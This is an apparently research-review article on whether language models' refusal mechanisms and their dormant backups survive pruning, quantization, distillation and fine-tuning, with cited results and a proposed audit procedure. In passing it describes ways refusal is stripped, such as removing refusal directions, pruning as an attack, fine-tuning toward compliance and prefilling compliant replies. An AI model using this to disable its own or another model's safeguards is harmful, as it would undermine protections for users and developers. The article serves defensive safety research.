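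Redundancy may give refusal only limited protection against fine-tuning. Disabling neurons removes some pathways and leaves the others intact, but fine-tuning can change all of them. Training a model to comply weakens whatever currently produces refusals. If a backup then takes over, further training can weaken that too, so redundancy might slow the loss of refusal without stopping it.

Dormant backups could still help against brief or accidental changes. Fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken the main pathway but barely change a backup that is inactive on that data. Researchers could test this with the same kind of fine-tuning test used for compressed models, with a control model that had the same safety training but with nothing disabled.

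## Can compression preserve redundancy?

No published study appears to have shown that backup components survive compression. Several methods keep a compressed model's refusal rate high, and some also protect or copy the components that produce a behaviour, but their tests do not cover backup components.

Papers on safe compression often treat three aims as one:

- **Keeping the safety score.** The compressed model refuses harmful requests as often as the original.
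- **Keeping the components.** The parts that produce refusals in the original still do so after compression.
- **Keeping the backups.** Refusal still survives the loss of some of those parts.

A model can lose redundancy without its score dropping. Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Llama3-8B that were equally safe until their refusal directions were removed, after which only one continued to refuse.

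### Why pruning tends to discard backups

Most pruning rules score each part by how much the intact model depends on it. Suppose a main head adds 4 to the refusal signal, and a backup adds nothing unless the main head is missing, when it adds 3. Removing the backup alone leaves the signal unchanged, removing the main head alone lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 4. These rules therefore rank the backup below a head that always adds 0.1, and delete the backup first.

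What the rule misses is the extra cost of losing both heads together,

$$\mu_{ij} = c_{ij} - c_i - c_j,$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the costs of removing each head alone and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of removing both. In the example, $\mu_{ij}$ is 4 − 1 − 0 = 3.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this extra damage for whole layers. They tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models with up to 14 billion parameters, usually removing layers in pairs. Except for a few essential layers, removing two nearby pairs together did more damage than the sum of removing each pair alone. When the researchers chose four pairs to remove based on the damage each did alone, perplexity was 33% higher than with the best possible choice in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

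One would expect this if neighbouring layers can compensate for each other. But Su and colleagues measured perplexity rather than self-repair, and damage could compound for other reasons.

To keep backups, a pruning rule has to score parts in a damaged model, as conditional co-ablation does. A more thorough search would not be enough. If the rule rescored every head after each deletion, the main head would score as essential only once the backup was already gone. Even a search through every combination would not favor keeping the backup, because the pruned model works just as well without it.

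Common pruning scores also seem to be a poor guide to where safety is fragile. Liu and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time, measured the loss of safety, and compared the results with two of these scores, including Wanda's. The scores often pointed to different layers than the safety measurements did.

### Protecting refusal during pruning and quantization

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to protect the components that produce refusals. Dynamic pruning keeps all the weights in memory but skips some calculations. It chooses which to skip for each new batch of prompts by running a few tokens ahead and estimating which channels matter. A channel here is a single number that an attention head or an MLP neuron passes on.

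Their method also compares the channels' activity with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the method reserves some places among the channels it keeps for those that were most active on harmful prompts. At 30% pruning, a layer with 1,000 channels keeps 700, and the method reserves 300 of those places. The paper's formula for the comparison appears to have its sign reversed, so this account follows the paper's written description.

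At that level, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak collection, compared with 38% under ordinary dynamic pruning and 32% under random pruning. Qwen2.5-14B wrongly accepted 9% of prompts, compared with 17% under ordinary dynamic pruning.

These results measure the safety score. The method is also meant to keep the components, but the researchers did not check whether the reserved channels produce refusals. A channel could be active on harmful prompts because it represents the topic, or even because it helps write a harmful answer. Reserving the same number of random channels would have been a useful control.

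The method would not protect a backup that stays dormant while the main components work. The backup's weights stay in memory and could be used for a later batch, but self-repair has to happen within the same run.

*Q-realign* describes a way to restore refusals during quantization. It starts with a model that has become less safe through fine-tuning. For each layer, the researchers first train a simple classifier on the original safe model to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations. They then choose the scaling and clipping used in quantization to minimize

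$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh-\hat{W}\hat{h}\rVert^2 + y\,\lambda \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, $W$ and $h$ are the layer's weights and activations, and hats mark their quantized versions. The classifier's score, $m$, is positive on the harmful side of its boundary. For a harmless request, minimizing the loss keeps the layer's output close to the original. For a harmful one, raising $m$ from −1 to 2 lowers the logarithm from 1.31 to 0.13, so minimizing the loss favours settings that make the request easier to recognize as harmful.

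After fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful, Llama-2-7B-chat had a harmfulness score of 40.4 out of 100. After 8-bit quantization with this method, its score was 7.9, and its accuracy on general questions fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. The main tests did not measure needless refusals.

The researchers also generated text directly from intermediate layers and found that refusals had returned there as well. This is some evidence about the components, since it shows that the method restored part of the internal process and not just the final answer. But many layers can carry the same signal and fail together if it is lost, and the researchers did not test for this by disabling components.

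### Copying mechanisms and tolerating damage

Distillation can transfer more than outputs. *Circuit Distillation* adds a term to the training loss that compares attention heads in the student and teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_c (1-s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the two heads in pair $c$. The heads' outputs can have different lengths, so the method compares them indirectly. It checks whether inputs that produce similar outputs in the teacher's head also do so in the student's.

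In one test, the models had to keep track of which object was in which box. The 8-billion-parameter teacher was right 85% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter student 72%. The researchers trained only the student's matched heads, about 11% of the total. Accuracy rose to 77% with the ordinary loss and 82% with the added term. When they paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 63%. The trained student's circuit still scored 79% with all other heads ablated, close to the teacher circuit's 81%.

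This is the most direct test of whether compression can keep the components, although the behaviour it tested was not refusal. The method would probably not copy dormant backups, because it pairs heads by how well each model performs when a single head is ablated, which does not reveal them. A version designed for backups could ablate the main heads in both models and train the student to match what remains in the teacher.

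Liu and colleagues instead trained models to tolerate small changes to their weights. Their method, zeroth-order optimization, estimates how to improve the weights $\theta$ by disturbing them in a random direction $v$ and comparing the loss $f$ on either side:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

If the loss is 1.3 on one side and 1.1 on the other, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $g$ equals $v$ and training moves the weights along $-v$. Since every measurement uses disturbed weights, training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

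The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short zeroth-order stage limited to the layers where disturbances weakened safety most. The table shows attack success rates.

| Condition | Original | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
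| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order stage added at most 2.3 points, which is only about seven answers if the test had 300 requests, as the published rates suggest. A comparison with the same number of additional ordinary steps provides somewhat better evidence for the zeroth-order stage. Averaged over three ways of scoring the replies, the zeroth-order steps led to lower attack success than the ordinary steps under every disturbance.

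This experiment measures the safety score after damage, a more demanding test than measuring it in an undamaged model. But it does not show that the model gained a backup. If refusal requires a signal of at least 10 and the signal has only one source, strengthening that source from 12 to 20 would help the model withstand noise. Refusal would still fail if the source were lost.

### Does retraining bring backups back?

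Developers often retrain a pruned model to recover what it lost. "What Breaks and What Comes Back" found that this could restore refusal almost completely if the retraining included safety examples. The recovered refusal score does not show that the model's backup mechanisms for refusing also returned. Like ordinary safety training, this kind of retraining does little to encourage a second way of refusing.

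Addition by Subtraction also disables neurons and retrains the model, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then restore the disabled neurons, so the model has both the old source of refusals and its replacement. A developer who prunes to save memory leaves those neurons out, so the pruned model has only the replacement, though it could refuse just as often.

Su and colleagues studied a repair that needs no retraining. It replaces a run of removed layers with a single linear map, which is fitted to imitate their combined effect and folded into a remaining layer. Without this repair, the best way to remove four or more pairs was always to spread the removals over two or three separate runs. With it, the best choice was to remove a single block, or a block and one other run.

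Repair can therefore make it more attractive to remove neighbouring layers together. If those layers were backups for each other, the repaired model could have good perplexity even with all of them removed.

### Has anyone compressed a model with redundant refusal?

No published study appears to have taken a model trained to spread refusal across more components, compressed it by quantization, distillation or pruning, and then tested it. The work on fail-closed alignment, Distributed Safety Alignment, Addition by Subtraction, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard concentrates on jailbreaks and deliberate damage.

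Xie and colleagues ran the closest test, using Wanda's scoring rule to prune weights as an attack. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received harmful answers after this pruning.

| Model | Untreated | Ordinary safety training | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 64 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 303 | 304 | 9 |

This is encouraging, because training had not used Wanda to choose which neurons to disable. But pruning for compression usually removes far more of a model, and it removes whatever seems least useful on ordinary text, which could include the new backups.

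These methods train models to work when some parts are missing, but quantization raises a different problem because rounding changes nearly every weight at once. Distillation may be the greatest threat to trained redundancy, because a student model can match its teacher's refusals while learning only one way to produce them.

To test this directly, researchers could compress a treated model and an untreated one in the same way, then repeat the damage tests on the original and compressed versions of each. Developers could also compress first and add redundancy afterwards. Coalson and Hong found that fail-closed alignment worked about as well when they trained only added weights equal to about 5% of the model's parameters. Developers already fine-tune 4-bit models in this way, so adding redundancy after compression should be practical to test.

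### How to audit a compressed model

An audit has to measure more than refusal rates. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) argues that the structure of refusal circuits predicts weaknesses that standard behavioural tests cannot detect. The following procedure combines behavioural tests with damage tests and does not require locating the components responsible for refusal.

A pruned or distilled model needs an uncompressed control of the same size, preferably from the same family and with similar training. Quantization doesn't change the number of components, so the best controls are an 8-bit version and copies with random weight errors as large as the rounding errors, both of which Kaya used.

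Auditors should compare the original and compressed models' refusals on the same requests, including ordinary requests, unfamiliar ones (such as requests in other languages or inside long documents), and harmless counterparts of each. They should count changes in both directions. When Kaya quantized Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits, 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, so compliance fell by 41 prompts, or about 10 percentage points.

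A change that is not statistically significant could still be large. Auditors should decide in advance how much change they would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Kaya's limit was 5 points. With an automated grader, the 90% interval for Qwen3-4B was −3.6 to +0.4, which is within the limit. With human labels it was −10.8 to +0.3, which does not rule out a change of more than 5 points.

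Auditors also need to read some of the replies. Al Hakim and colleagues found that Gemma-7B gave no unsafe answers after one kind of quantization, but 99.8% of its replies were invalid. Cutting replies short can also mislead auditors. Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and the automated grader found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while human labels implied 38%. The gap apparently arose because many replies were cut off just as the model began to comply.

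Auditors could switch off a random 2% of each model's attention heads, measure how often it refuses harmful requests, then restore the heads and repeat this many times. They should also run the test with the same number of heads disabled in every model, since 2% is fewer heads in a smaller model. A badly damaged model may fail to give harmful answers simply because it can't write anything useful, so the test should include harmless tasks too.

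The spread of refusal rates across trials matters as much as the mean. Suppose the original model refuses about 90% of harmful requests in each of ten trials, while the compressed model refuses 95% in nine trials and 45% in the tenth. Both average 90%, but the compressed model may have a single point of failure. If one head is critical and each trial has a 2% chance of disabling it, ten trials would disable it at least once only 18% of the time, and 100 trials would do so 87% of the time.

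Auditors could measure self-repair on a harmless task, and indirect object identification is a good choice if all the models can do it. They would ablate the main attention heads so that each model has the same direct loss, then measure how much of that loss the remaining components restore and how much of the behaviour survives. This would show whether compression damaged self-repair on that task, but compression might affect refusal differently.

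If the compressed model does worse under random damage than both the original and the same-size control, compression has probably made it more fragile. If the control does equally badly, the compressed model's smaller size is a better explanation. A loss of self-repair on the harmless task would make lost backups a more plausible cause, but confirming this would require restoring the refusal backups.

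### Paying for spare capacity

Compression saves memory by cutting what a model does not need in normal use. This can include backups, which are useful mainly when something goes wrong. A developer who wants to keep them has to give up some of the memory savings.

Preserving redundancy could take little extra memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Keeping a tenth of the weights at 16 bits would raise the 4 gigabytes to 5.2, which gives up a tenth of the savings. The weights added by fail-closed training would take about 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits, although nobody seems to have tested whether they would still work with a 4-bit model.

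Where the extra memory goes also matters. Kaya tried two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B that used more memory than the default, one with finer scales and one with some weights at 6 bits. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, harmful compliance was 4.1 points higher than in the original model with finer scales and 8.0 points higher with the 6-bit weights, compared with 6.2 for the default 4-bit version. None of the 8-bit versions changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, but 8 bits takes roughly twice the memory of 4.

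Redundancy can also make refusal harder to correct. "Beyond Shallow Alignment" argues that refusal should be spread across types of component and that developers should be able to correct it with small local edits. These goals can conflict, because a developer who wants to fix a needless refusal may have to change every pathway that produces it.

A developer could put a lot of work into making a model's refusal redundant and have no control over whether that redundancy survives in the versions people use. As Kaya notes, third parties often make the 4-bit copies of a model, sometimes with a single command. Publishing compressed versions that have passed an audit would help, though it would not stop others from making their own.

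The fairest comparison is between models that fit in the same memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits both need about 4 gigabytes. The larger model has more components that could serve as backups, but the smaller one stores its weights more precisely. If the smaller model also had redundancy training, it might keep refusing harmful requests after more damage than the larger one could withstand, even if the larger one were more capable.
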